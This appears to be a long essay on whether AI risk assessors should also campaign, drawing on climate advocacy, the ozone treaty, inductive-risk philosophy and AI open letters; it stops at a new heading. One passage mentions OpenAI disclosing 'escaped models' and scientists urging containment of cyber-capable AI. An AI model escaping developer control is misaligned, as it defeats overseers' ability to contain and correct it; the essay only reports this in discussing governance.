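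The climate scientist Michael Mann called Büntgen's claims "superficial" and "naive". Van Eck, Messling and Hayhoe argued in *Challenging the neutrality myth in climate science and activism* (2024) that activism does not inherently bias research. A contributor to the climate scientists' blog RealClimate (2024) thought that people often attack a scientist for advocating at all because they would rather not explain which of her values they reject. That is probably true of some critics of advocacy, but it doesn't answer Büntgen, because one can share all of a campaigner's values and still worry about how she handles her data.

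The worry applies to AI too. Suppose a researcher signs a petition to ban models that deceive people, and a month later has to judge whether a new model's odd answers count as deception. If she decides that they don't, she weakens her own campaign. Readers who know about the petition can treat her finding more carefully, but the petition doesn't show whether it is wrong. A company researcher who owns shares in the developer also has a stake, though he may never have signed a petition. Applying Büntgen's standard to both would exclude many of the people who know the most about advanced models. It may be more practical to have someone with neither stake repeat the test.

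Climate scientists disagree about whether to advocate. *Advocacy*, which draws on interviews with 47 of them, found that the case against it rested on concerns about biased science and the abuse of authority. The case for it rested on the duty to inform and warn the public and the responsibility to defend science. The same person could hold several of these views.

### From the pause letter to the incident registry

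The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, started the first of the large AI campaigns in March 2023 with an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors", and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs couldn't arrange the pause quickly. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols that made systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The institute stressed in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the signatories were not asking for a halt to all AI research.

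The institute invited the public to sign online and now counts 31,810 signatures. In *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), it described the signatories as experts, researchers, industry figures and other leaders.

Two months after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, according to *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). They included Bengio, his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, professors from Chinese universities, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No leader of Meta had signed by the time of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement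 Press Release* (2023). The signatories did not address a government or ask for a particular measure. In a preamble, the organisers said they hoped to "open up discussion" because people found the most severe risks hard to talk about, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023).

The call for red lines followed in September 2025, during the UN General Assembly. Two nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, organised it. Signatories urged governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", but didn't specify what the lines should be. The organisers give examples, such as bans on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons and on systems that can copy themselves without human permission, but they endorse none of these and leave the definitions to talks between scientists and diplomats.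 For enforcement, they suggest a treaty, national laws that include licensing, and an inspection body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings of Chinese and Western scientists, had already produced some specific lines.

More than 300 prominent people and over 90 organisations have signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. The signatories include 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or Turing Award and 11 former heads of state and ministers. Chinese signatories include the computer scientist Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and the AI developer Z.ai. The organisers suggest that the UN Panel publish a brief on the scientific consensus about "technically clear and verifiable red lines". If it did, the Panel would be supplying material for a campaign that both its co-chairs have joined.

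A month later, in October 2025, the Future of Life Institute released a statement on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be developed safely and controllably, as well as "strong public buy-in". They don't specify who should impose the ban, though only governments could enforce it. Requiring scientific consensus would give scientists unusual power, because the ban would continue as long as enough of them disagreed.

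Hundreds of scientists, politicians, entrepreneurs and artists signed the statement at its launch, according to SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025). The headline overstated the demand, which concerned superintelligence. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI at about the human level, which would presumably arrive sooner. The Center for AI Safety soon reported 50,000 signatures, and the Future of Life Institute now counts 134,015. Few of the signatories can be AI researchers, so the total is better evidence of public support than of expert opinion.

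In July 2026, days after OpenAI's disclosure about its escaped models, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Because no company or country wants to slow down alone, they asked the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools" for controlling the speed of automated AI development. The number of signatories later passed 1,250, according to Information Age.

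Around 400 scientists from 34 countries, again including Hinton and Bengio, made the most detailed request on 13 October 2026. They called for an international body to set containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks and to keep a registry of significant security incidents, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). They said developers should at first isolate such models from outside networks and accept independent oversight. They also asked organisations that build or test these models to adopt strict containment immediately rather than wait for governments. A month earlier, six companies had signed a White House accord on voluntary safety measures, which the scientists considered insufficient.

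Riehl (2026) reports in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* that David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who signed, said the drafters had first talked to people in both AI and computer security. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He has argued that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures and had little to do with existential risk. Even if he is right, a registry could be worth having, because engineers learn from records of failures.

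### How much each campaign asks for

The table sorts the six campaigns by the kind of demand.

| Kind of demand | Campaign | Addressed to | Signatories | What would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Extinction statement, May 2023 | Nobody in particular | Over 350 executives, researchers and engineers | Hard to say; wider concern about the risk |
| Creating an option | Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | US government | 1,171 company employees at launch | US support for an international effort to build the tools |
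| An institution | Containment letter, October 2026 | Governments and AI developers | About 400 scientists | A body with standards and an incident registry |
| Prohibition, contents left open | Red lines call, September 2025 | Governments | Over 300 prominent people and 90 organisations | An enforceable agreement by the end of 2026 |
| Prohibition until two conditions are met | Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Nobody by name | 134,015 people | A ban that only scientific consensus and public support could lift |
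| Temporary prohibition | Pause letter, March 2023 | AI labs, then governments | 31,810 people | Six months without training anything above GPT-4 |

A drastic demand, such as a ban on superintelligence, can still be vague, because nobody can say in advance which training run would break the ban. An incident registry is a more modest demand, but anyone could check whether one existed.

Vague demands are easier to sign because people who disagree about the remedy can still agree on a warning. Three company heads could endorse the extinction sentence without committing themselves to anything. But a vague demand falls short of Nelson and Vucetich's standard of laying out every premise. Almost everybody wants to avoid extinction. People dispute how likely it is, and the signatories left that premise out. The containment letter comes closer to the standard. It also fits Oreskes' rule about expertise,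 at least where security researchers recommend cutting dangerous models off from outside networks. They have less authority on how to set up an international regulator.

*Pacing the Frontier* lies between brokering and advocacy. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune that he had talked to many of the signatories and "they don't want a pause". They want the world to be able to slow down later if it has to. At present no government can choose to slow AI development everywhere, because nobody has the tools to coordinate it. Creating those tools would give governments that option without requiring them to use it, which resembles the work of an honest broker, who tries to widen the range of choices.

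An honest broker would only describe the tools, but the signatories ask a government to help create them. They don't ask for tools to speed AI up. Officials who oppose any slowdown could reasonably see the project as a first step towards one, because the tools would make slowing down easier. Some signatories do want a slowdown. Leo Gao of OpenAI added a personal comment that "we must coordinate to slow down the race", while John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote more cautiously of a "possible need for coordination mechanisms". Information Age reported that the signatories had "begged the US government to slow down AI development", although they had jointly asked only for help creating the tools.

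The signatories want an international effort but appeal only to the US government, which may also affect how other countries respond. Many of them work for American companies that lead the field and might benefit if everyone slowed down together. One Anthropic employee commented that a US-supported effort was "existential" for "the liberties of the free world". A Chinese official who read that comment would have some reason to doubt that the tools were meant for China as much as for the United States.

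## The case that no assessment is free of values

Büntgen wants scientists to begin a study without a vested interest in the outcome. Many philosophers of science think that even a scientist who managed this would have to make value judgements before reporting her findings. If they are right, there are no neutral experts to choose over partisan ones, and it would be more useful to ask which values went into an assessment and whether readers can see them. Brown reports that most specialists now reject the ideal of value-free science, though the question is not fully settled. Stamenkovic (2024) writes of a "value-laden turn" in the field.

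### How sure is sure enough

The American philosopher Richard Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists use their values when they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely, so the scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. People would want to be very sure before accepting that a drug contained no lethal dose of a poison, but less sure before accepting that a batch of belt buckles had no defects. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be that their first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form. Scientists also use their values when they choose what to study, but Rudner found this a weak argument against value-free science, since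 opponents could answer that the choice comes before the science begins.

The philosopher Carl Hempel later called this problem inductive risk, meaning the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim. Heather Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, showed that scientists run the same risk long before they reach a conclusion. Her main case is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant, for two years. Pathologists examined the female rats' livers for that study, again in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and again in 1990 for the paper industry. They counted different numbers of tumours on the same slides. The seven pathologists in 1990 had new standards meant to make classification clearer, but they still disagreed and had to vote, counting four votes out of seven as a "consensus". Maine relaxed its dioxin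 rules after the recount.

If a pathologist calls every borderline growth harmless, some cancers will be missed and regulators may then allow too much dioxin. Calling them all malignant will raise some false alarms, and companies may pay to follow unnecessary rules. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would not have solved this problem, because the higher doses had visibly damaged the livers. An AI tester faces a similar choice when deciding whether a model's odd answer counts as deception.

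Some philosophers think that whoever uses the research should weigh the consequences of error. Douglas replies that users can't weigh risks they never hear about, and a regulator who reads a tumour count doesn't see the borderline slides behind it. In a later book, Douglas (2009) holds that values may help scientists decide how much evidence is enough, but must not dictate what they take to be true, since wanting something to be true doesn't make it so.

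### Two honest panels

A little arithmetic shows how much can depend on this. Suppose a panel is deciding whether to warn governments that AI will soon allow small groups to shut down power grids. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real. Let *F* be the harm from a false alarm, which might lead governments to restrict useful models needlessly, and let *M* be the harm from staying silent when the danger is real.

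The expected cost of warning is (1 − *p*) × *F*, and the expected cost of silence is *p* × *M*. The panel should warn when silence would cost more:

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, which rearranges to *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If the missed harm is nineteen times as bad as the false alarm, the threshold is 5%. If the two are equally bad, it is 50%. Two panels with these thresholds could see the same evidence and both conclude that the probability is 20%. The panel with the 5% threshold would write that AI poses a serious danger to power grids, while the panel with the 50% threshold would write that the evidence doesn't yet justify a warning. Both would have read the evidence correctly and reported honestly.

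More research may not make the panels agree. If new tests raised the probability from 20% to 40%, the first panel would still warn and the second still wouldn't. They would agree only if the probability fell below 5% or rose above 50%.

The formula simplifies by assuming that a warning would prevent the whole harm. If it would prevent only half, the first panel should halve *M*, which raises its threshold to about 9.5%. The formula also adds up costs that fall on different people. A country with leading AI companies would bear much of the cost of a false alarm, while a missed attack could happen anywhere. Two governments could therefore accept the same 20% and still disagree about whether the panel should have warned them.

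Courts sometimes settle how much proof is enough. Jasanoff (1992), in *Science, Politics, and the Renegotiation of Expertise at EPA*, recounts that a federal appeals court in 1976 allowed the EPA to restrict industry without being certain of harm. The judges wrote that agencies "are not limited to scientific fact, to 95% certainties". The international AI panels have no such court above them, so their members have to choose a threshold of proof themselves, even if they don't notice they are doing so.

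### Who draws the line

Rudner and Douglas argue that values enter into scientific work. Jasanoff adds that people negotiate which questions count as scientific. In a 1980 case about lead, companies argued that the EPA should count only "clearly harmful" effects as adverse. The court disagreed and held that the agency didn't need a medical consensus that an effect was harmful. Industry and the agency fought over the seemingly medical question of whether a mild effect is "adverse" because the answer helped determine how strict the rules could be.

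Jasanoff (1987), in *Contested boundaries in policy-relevant science*, describes how such disputes strain science. Scrutiny exposes weaknesses in scientific claims while an agency is making a rule, and regulators then have to build a plausible scientific case for what they want to do. Governments often try to avoid the problem by giving risk assessment to scientists and risk management to officials. *Technocratic legitimacy and the value-free ideal* (2023) makes the harsher charge that this division only maintains a façade of value-freedom. There is nearly always a reasonable technical case for a different method, so a party with money and connections can usually find a qualified expert to make it.

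Experts mostly draw the line between objective analysis and politics themselves. Jasanoff (2003) writes in *Technologies of Humility* that the politics of drawing it therefore "remains locked away from public review and criticism". She also argues that experts' methods draw more attention to well-defined, short-term risks than to vague, long-term ones. Toxicologists, for example, have usually assessed one chemical at a time, although people are exposed to many at once. After the 1984 Bhopal disaster, in which a US-designed chemical plant in India killed thousands, the chemical industry improved its accounting and communication, but nobody developed new methods for judging the risks of moving a technology into a very different industrial culture.

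On this view, choosing which risks to assess is already a political act. Rudner's opponents would reply that the choice comes before the science. That is a fair answer for a single researcher, because someone else can study what she neglects, but a poor one for an official panel, because ministers may base their own priorities on the risks it covers. The UN Panel leaves out military AI because the General Assembly told it to, so that choice is at least easy to see.

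### Betz's reply: let the reader set the threshold

Gregor Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, accepts that Rudner's argument works if scientists have to answer yes or no, but denies that they do. They can give a range, say that something is possible, or state what follows from each of several assumptions. They can keep weakening a claim until it is as certain as the fact that coal burns. Elected governments can then decide how much risk to accept. Betz's example is the IPCC's guidance to its authors, which matches the type of statement to the state of knowledge. Authors may give a full probability distribution for a quantity they understand well, and only an order of magnitude or the direction of change for one they understand less well.

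By this method, both panels in the power grid example would report 20% and stop there. Rudner had already objected that a scientist who reports a probability of 20% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 20%, and has to decide whether the evidence for that hypothesis is strong enough. Betz's answer is to hedge further, but hedging can make a finding less useful. Ward and Creel, in *To Hedge or Not to Hedge*, give the example of a forecast that the average surface temperature will change by between −5°C and 15°C over the next century. The forecast is almost certainly true, but no government could plan with it. They still recommend hedging in many cases, because it can make a finding usable by people who don't share the scientists' standards.

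Suppose now that the panel has to write a summary of ten lines, or about 150 words, for ministers who will read nothing else. Betz supplies a model statement from a "frank scientist" who compares two policies. It runs to roughly 240 words, and that is with symbols standing in for the actual consequences. A panel could be briefer about a single risk:

"We put the chance of such an attack by 2030 at 10% to 30%. Governments that consider a missed attack nineteen times as bad as a false alarm have reason to prepare now, while those that consider the two equally bad can wait."

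This wording is clear and leaves the threshold to the reader, but it takes about 40 words, so the summary has room for only three risks. If the panel has studied ten, it must leave out seven. Hedging, as Betz proposes, can keep the panel's threshold out of each sentence, but the panel must still choose which risks to include. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, likewise concludes that, for pragmatic reasons, science advisers must make value judgements.

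### Pielke's reply: offer more options

Pielke has less to defend, because he never required an honest broker to be free of values. Dotson (2022) points out in *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?* that both Pielke's brokers and his advocates recognise that facts and values mix. A committee whose members hold strong opinions could still set out a range of options, including some they dislike.

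This is also hard to do in ten lines. The minister in the earlier example had six options, including faster adoption of AI. Giving each one a line would leave four lines for the evidence and almost no space for what each option would cost. The panel would have to merge or drop some options, and whichever it put first would probably get the most attention.

Readers can at least check a list of options. An official who favours faster adoption will see at once if that option is missing, but she can't tell from the word "serious" whether the panel's threshold was 5% or 50%. In this respect, a list of options loses less when shortened than a carefully hedged finding does. But the panel still has to choose a threshold, because if it thinks a 20% risk is too small to mention, it won't list ways of dealing with that risk.

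### What this means for a panel

If values can't be kept out, a panel can at least declare them. Rudner thought that objectivity in science lay partly in being precise about which value judgements an inquiry contained. Carrier (2021), in *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?*, suggests that advisers state social values as separate premises, without endorsing them, and prepare several policy packages for different goals. An AI panel might write, "We treated a missed attack as ten times as bad as a false alarm." A minister who prefers another ratio can then redo the calculation, if the panel also reports the probability. Betz notes that Douglas, too, favours making findings conditional on stated values, so Betz and Douglas, though opponents, would want rather similar summaries.

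Such a sentence would be awkward to publish, since a government that disliked the warning could attack the ratio instead of the evidence. It would also be incomplete. Ward and Creel cite the worry that values influence so many small choices that scientists themselves can't identify them all.

A second recommendation is to report disagreement. The pathologists of 1990 could have published how they split on each slide. If a panel warns only when every member agrees, the member with the highest threshold decides whether it warns. If some members would warn at 5% and others at 50%, the panel will say nothing about a 20% risk, and readers may take its silence for reassurance. Reporting that 26 of 40 members would issue a warning avoids this, though opponents will cite the 14 who would not. Jasanoff concedes that openness often makes controversies worse, because the parties pick apart each other's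 positions instead of deliberating.

The third is to choose members who differ. Jasanoff studied American advisory committees and concluded that their power to settle mixed questions of science and policy depended on their probity, representativeness, transparency, and accountability to courts and the public. When members differ, one group's ratio of *M* to *F* is less likely to go unnoticed, though the members still can't calculate the correct ratio. For AI, the panel would need both people who stand to lose from a false alarm and people who stand to lose from a missed harm. Choosing members from different countries won't ensure this on its own, because 40 computer scientists from 40 countries may share a threshold that nurses or shopkeepers in any of those countries would reject.

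## The case for separate bodies for assessment and campaigning

Even if a panel declared its threshold, published its members' disagreements and included nurses alongside computer scientists, it still could not itself demand a law. People who take the fourth position accept this limit, as long as one organisation does the assessment and another exists to campaign.

Assessors and campaigners would each lose something if they merged into one body. Assessors need governments to nominate experts, comment on drafts and read the finished assessment. A government that opposes a ban on superintelligence has little reason to do any of this for people who are demanding one. Campaigners in a body set up by governments would have to soften their demands until those governments could accept them.

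### Boundary organisations

Much of the theory comes from David Guston, an American political scientist, who uses the term "boundary organisation" for a body that stands between science and politics and answers to both. *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science* (Guston, Clark and colleagues, 2000) gives three criteria. People from both sides take part, along with professionals who mediate between them. The body is separately accountable to each side. It also gives them a place to make "boundary objects", which each side can use for its own purposes. For example, a scientist can use a patent to show that she was the first to invent something, and a politician can use it to show that research money produced something.

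The Health Effects Institute came close to this. In the late 1970s the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the car industry distrusted each other's research on exhaust fumes. An executive at an engine maker and an EPA official persuaded both sides to pay equally for a new institute, at about $3 million a year each. Archibald Cox, the former Watergate prosecutor, chaired its board. One committee chose the research and another criticised the results, and the institute published the criticism with the study. In 1993 reviewers from the National Academy of Sciences found the research good but lacking in relevance and timeliness, which in Cash and Clark's terms means the institute had credibility but was short of salience.

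Guston only partly supports the case for separation. He thought it was a mistake to divide science neatly from politics, and he wanted boundary organisations to mix the interests of both. But a body that answers to two opposed sides can hardly campaign for one of them. If the institute's staff had lobbied for tighter exhaust limits, they would probably have lost the car makers' half of the budget. His theory therefore supports excluding campaigners from such bodies while including officials and companies.

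Keeping politics from taking over science is harder when several countries are involved. Clark noted that in ozone diplomacy people presumed that scientific findings were tainted by the interests of the country that produced them. Guston believed that a boundary organisation remains stable because it is tied to both science and politics. *Nondemarcated Spaces of Knowledge-Informed Policy Making*, a critique of his concept as applied to international relations, argues that politics is more likely to take over science than the other way round. A body that answers to rival governments is also tied to the politics of each one.

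### Rowland's campaign

The best precedent is the ozone layer. In December 1973 Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina, a young researcher in his group at the University of California, Irvine, finished checking their calculations on CFCs. These chemicals hardly react with anything in the lower atmosphere, so they drift up into the stratosphere, where harsh ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine. The chlorine then destroys ozone in two steps:

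Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second step releases the chlorine atom, which can then react again, so each CFC molecule ends up destroying thousands of ozone molecules. When Rowland's wife asked how the work was going, he answered, "Good, but it might be the end of the world," according to the memoir *F. Sherwood Rowland* (Finlayson-Pitts, Blake and Ravishankara, 2022).

Rowland and Molina published their work on CFCs and ozone in *Nature* in 1974. They then held a press conference with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and called for a boycott and a ban on CFC hairsprays, deodorants and pesticide sprays. They warned that a 10% loss of ozone could cause up to 80,000 extra skin cancers a year in the United States. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and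 colleagues, 2018) describes the response. CFC makers bought full-page advertisements questioning the science, industry blacklisted academics who campaigned, and a trade magazine suggested that Rowland and Molina worked for the KGB. Rowland's invitations to give seminars dried up for almost a decade, and few graduate students applied to work with him.

The campaign still succeeded in the United States. SC Johnson broke with the rest of the aerosol industry and advertised CFC-free sprays, and others followed. By the time US agencies banned non-essential CFC sprays in 1978, almost every American company had already given them up. Canada, Sweden and the Netherlands also passed bans, but the rest of Europe kept using CFC sprays.

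### Watson's assessments

Robert Watson, a British chemist at NASA, took the other role. Around 1980 he noticed that governments and agencies had produced at least six reports on ozone within about two years. Watson said in an interview quoted in *Transnational Policy Networks and the Role of Advocacy Scientists* (Grundmann, 2002) that industry and others "were looking rather at the differences than at the commonalities". He set out to replace these reports with a single one.

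A British government scientist told Watson that he couldn't join a NASA programme, so Watson brought in the World Meteorological Organization as a sponsor, which allowed the scientist to take part. The sponsors could suggest names but had no say over who wrote or reviewed the text. About 150 scientists worked on the assessment published in 1986, which ran to nearly 1,100 pages, according to *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005) by Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator of the treaty that followed.

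Watson was sure that CFCs threatened the ozone layer, but he avoided saying what governments should do about it. He thought that nobody would trust an assessment to be neutral if its chair had taken a side. He slipped once, at a hearing in 1985, when Senator John Chafee asked his opinion and he said he would favour a worldwide freeze and a cut of about 20%. He had no objection to Rowland campaigning, because Rowland spoke as an individual scientist, while Watson ran the assessment.

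The two roles overlapped, since Rowland also worked on the assessments. On the Ozone Trends Panel, which reported in 1988, he helped ensure that the scientists examined ozone losses by latitude and season instead of relying on a global yearly average. He also helped write a set of common questions about ozone for non-specialists. Watson protected the chair's neutrality but seems to have been quite relaxed about everyone else's.

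In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol. They agreed to halve CFCs by 1998 and to restrict trade in them with countries that stayed out. The next year Mostafa Tolba, the head of the UN Environment Programme, organised four panels, on science, environmental effects, technology and economics, to advise on tightening the treaty. The panels published their findings without political censorship. For the technology panel, Tolba favoured experts from companies and armed forces that had already pledged to give up the chemicals. Their knowledge of replacements made them a sensible choice, although an odd one for a neutral panel. Governments have since amended the treaty five times, and NOAA, the US agency for oceans and the atmosphere, lists eleven scientific assessments between 1985 and 2022.

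### Separation or spray cans?

Benedick credits the assessments, calling an accepted common body of data "the prerequisite for a political solution" among governments that had started far apart. Grundmann disagrees. He thinks the assessments gave the controls scientific legitimacy, but most of the pressure for them came from public concern, which was stirred up by a network that included Rowland and other campaigning scientists. When governments signed the treaty, scientists had no agreed explanation for the Antarctic ozone hole, and the report that confirmed ozone losses elsewhere came out six months later.

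The timing only partly supports him, because Watson's large assessment had been available since 1986. His evidence on public concern is weaker. He counts eight articles in the *New York Times* in the weeks before Montreal, against two in the German press, and infers that American attention drove American policy. But reporters may have been following a government that was already pushing for controls.

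A third explanation would make both Rowland and Watson matter less. Grundmann's later article, *Ozone and climate governance* (2018), points out that five companies in four countries dominated CFC production and that substitutes were becoming available at low cost. US producers also complained that the American spray ban gave their European rivals an unfair advantage, so they had a reason to want rules that applied to everyone. In September 1986 a coalition of about 500 American producers and users announced that it would accept international controls.

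In *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (2023), the economist Eugenie Dugoua tested whether substitutes for CFCs were ready before the treaty by tracking the 14 molecules that experts considered the best replacements. She found few patents or scientific articles mentioning them before 1987, and no upward trend. She then compared them with industrial chemicals that had similar uses but were unrelated to ozone. After the treaty, patents on the CFC substitutes rose by about 400% and articles by about 500%. A second method gave smaller increases, of about 135% and 180%. The number of patents climbed gradually, without the burst straight after the signing that would be expected if companies had been holding back finished inventions.

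Anyone could replace an aerosol deodorant with a roll-on, which made the 1978 ban on CFC aerosols much easier. Refrigerators and air conditioners needed new chemicals, and most of the work on those came after the Montreal Protocol. In 1987 a team of experts assembled by the EPA still expected the new chemicals to cost three to five times as much to make as CFCs.

Separation probably helped, but this history doesn't isolate its effect, because we can't observe what would have happened in the 1980s if Watson had also led a boycott. Rowland's campaign contributed to a national ban, which gave American companies a motive to support a treaty. Watson's assessment gave governments one report to argue over instead of six. A single organisation would have struggled to do both, particularly in Europe, where governments were defending their own chemical companies.

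AI resembles the ozone case in that a small number of companies in a few countries make the product. But companies that sold aerosol deodorants could switch to roll-ons, while a company that gives up its most capable AI model has no comparable substitute to sell.

### Who does what in AI

Nobody planned a similar division of labour for AI, but something like it has grown up.

| Role | Body | What it does | Whose cooperation it needs |
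|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Safety Report | Reviews research on the most capable AI | Governments and outside experts |
| Assessment | UN Panel | Reports yearly on non-military AI | The General Assembly and donors |
| Testing | Government institutes in Britain and the US | Test advanced models | Their own governments and AI developers |
| Testing | METR | Measures what models can do | AI developers and donors |
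| Campaigning | Future of Life Institute | Organises open letters; also grades AI companies on safety | Donors and signatories |
| Campaigning | Center for AI Safety | Organised the extinction statement; also does research | Donors and signatories |
| Campaigning | ControlAI | Lobbies lawmakers for limits on superintelligence | Donors and lawmakers |
| Campaigning | PauseAI | Organises protests for a pause | Volunteers and donors |

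The testers in the middle most resemble the Health Effects Institute, because they have to keep the trust of the companies they examine. The American tester, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reached testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. A presidential order in June set up a voluntary scheme under which developers can give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, could not say whether CAISI would have any part in it. CAISI also answers only to the US government, so although it can act as an intermediary between American companies and officials, a ministry in Beijing would reasonably see it as part of the American side.

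Campaigners can choose their allies more freely than assessment bodies can. In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and PauseAI backed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a statement about keeping humans in charge of AI. Other supporters included the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Progressive Democrats of America. That range is impressive for a lobby, but a UN panel could not have joined without appearing to take a side in American politics.

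METR's doubling time shows how a finding moves from testers to assessors and then into an appeal for action. The UN Panel repeated the figure with its qualifiers. Tanner and colleagues, summarising the Panel, referred more broadly to "agentic systems' software task capacity" and left out that the figure came from a single study. UN Secretary-General Guterres then campaigned for action. He told governments not to wait, and five days later in Geneva he called for a global system of AI governance, controls on autonomous weapons, and renewable energy for all AI data centres by 2030.

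The Panel's members had recommended none of those measures, so in that sense the arrangement worked. But the Panel is not allowed to cover military AI, so the case for controlling autonomous weapons can't have come from its report, though anyone who followed both events could easily have assumed it did.

### Shared people, shared money and confused audiences

Guterres had also proposed the Panel's 40 members, which makes it awkward for him to campaign with their findings. Bengio is a more obvious example of overlap, since he both leads assessments and signs campaign letters. The ozone scientists allowed contributors to combine the two roles, but not the chair. AI researchers could adopt that rule without barring anyone from writing a chapter.

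Funding is harder to separate, because a few donors who worry about catastrophic risks have paid for a good deal of both the research and the campaigning. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, helped found the Future of Life Institute and has also funded AI safety research. Critics have raised similar questions about the UN Panel's donors. Organisations that share a funder may reach different conclusions, but the shared funding gives suspicious officials a reason to treat them as one.

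The Health Effects Institute also had shared funders, and they made it more credible because they disagreed with each other and paid equal amounts. An AI evaluator that got half its budget from developers and half from people who want to restrain them would be in a similar position. An evaluator whose work both Washington and Beijing were meant to trust would need equal funding from the two governments, which is hard to imagine at present.

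The audience may not notice the separation, even if the two bodies have different staff and funding. In early 1987 American environmentalists went to Britain and criticised its government's position on CFCs in television interviews and the press. Although they were private citizens, the British government asked the US State Department in April to restrain them, as Grundmann recounts from Benedick's history of the negotiations. If officials in a close ally expected Washington to control American campaigners, officials in a rival state are unlikely to be more careful to distinguish a Future of Life Institute statement from a report whose chair signed that statement.

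### The radical flank

Some people think campaigners help moderates even when audiences confuse the two, because a demand to ban superintelligence makes a registry of security incidents look like a modest request. Sociologists call this the radical flank effect. It can also hurt moderates, if people take the most extreme group as typical and turn against the whole movement.

The ozone case loosely fits the hopeful version. In 1986, 79 European and American environmental groups demanded a complete end to CFCs within ten years. In February 1987 the chair of the negotiations still thought a cut of 10 to 20% was the most anyone could achieve in a decade, yet governments agreed to 50% that September. But much else had changed by then, including the position of American industry. Benedick also remembers the ozone campaigners as restrained. He thinks climate campaigners who later exaggerated their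 case provoked a strong reaction from industry.

Experiments on climate protest give mixed results:

- Social Change Lab, a British research group, surveyed 1,415 people before and after Just Stop Oil blocked the M25 motorway around London in 2022. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group.
- *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* found no such benefit for a moderate group. Accounts of protesters blocking public transport or damaging infrastructure reduced support for the protesters, for joining the movement and for policies such as a carbon tax. The more extreme the action, the bigger the drop.
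- Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes an experiment in which people disliked an extreme group but came away more worried about climate change, and more willing to act, than people who had seen a moderate protest.
- In an Austrian experiment with 1,407 adults, *They're going too far*, moderate activists gained support by publicly distancing themselves from radicals.

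A 2025 review by Chamberlain and Madsen, summarised in the University of Hamburg's *How (radical) protest affects publics*, likewise found that radicals can either strengthen or weaken moderates. Results may differ partly because the experiments used different comparisons. An extreme protest can worry people more than a quiet march does, yet leave them less willing to support a tax than if there had been no protest.

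These experiments mostly tested tactics, whereas the AI campaigns in the table differ more in their demands. Simpson and colleagues, whose 2022 experiments found a radical flank effect, attributed it to radical tactics and not to a radical agenda. The effect may therefore not extend to a signed statement calling for a ban, which makes a radical demand through a moderate tactic. The participants were also members of the public, and a minister who has to negotiate with a rival state may react differently.

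The effect has a further drawback for assessors. Moderate campaigners gain from the contrast with radicals because people see both as parts of one movement. To gain in the same way, a panel would have to look like the reasonable wing of the campaign to restrict AI, which would give the governments that most dislike the campaign a good excuse to ignore the panel.

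## Does taking a side cost scientists public trust?

In experiments, a scientist who calls for a policy usually loses little or no trust with the average reader, though scientists who stay out of campaigns often say that taking a side would make the public trust them less. Social scientists have been testing this for more than a decade, mostly on Americans and mostly about climate change. They have also found that when a scientific journal endorses a presidential candidate, supporters of the other candidate trust the journal much less.

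### Asking for a policy

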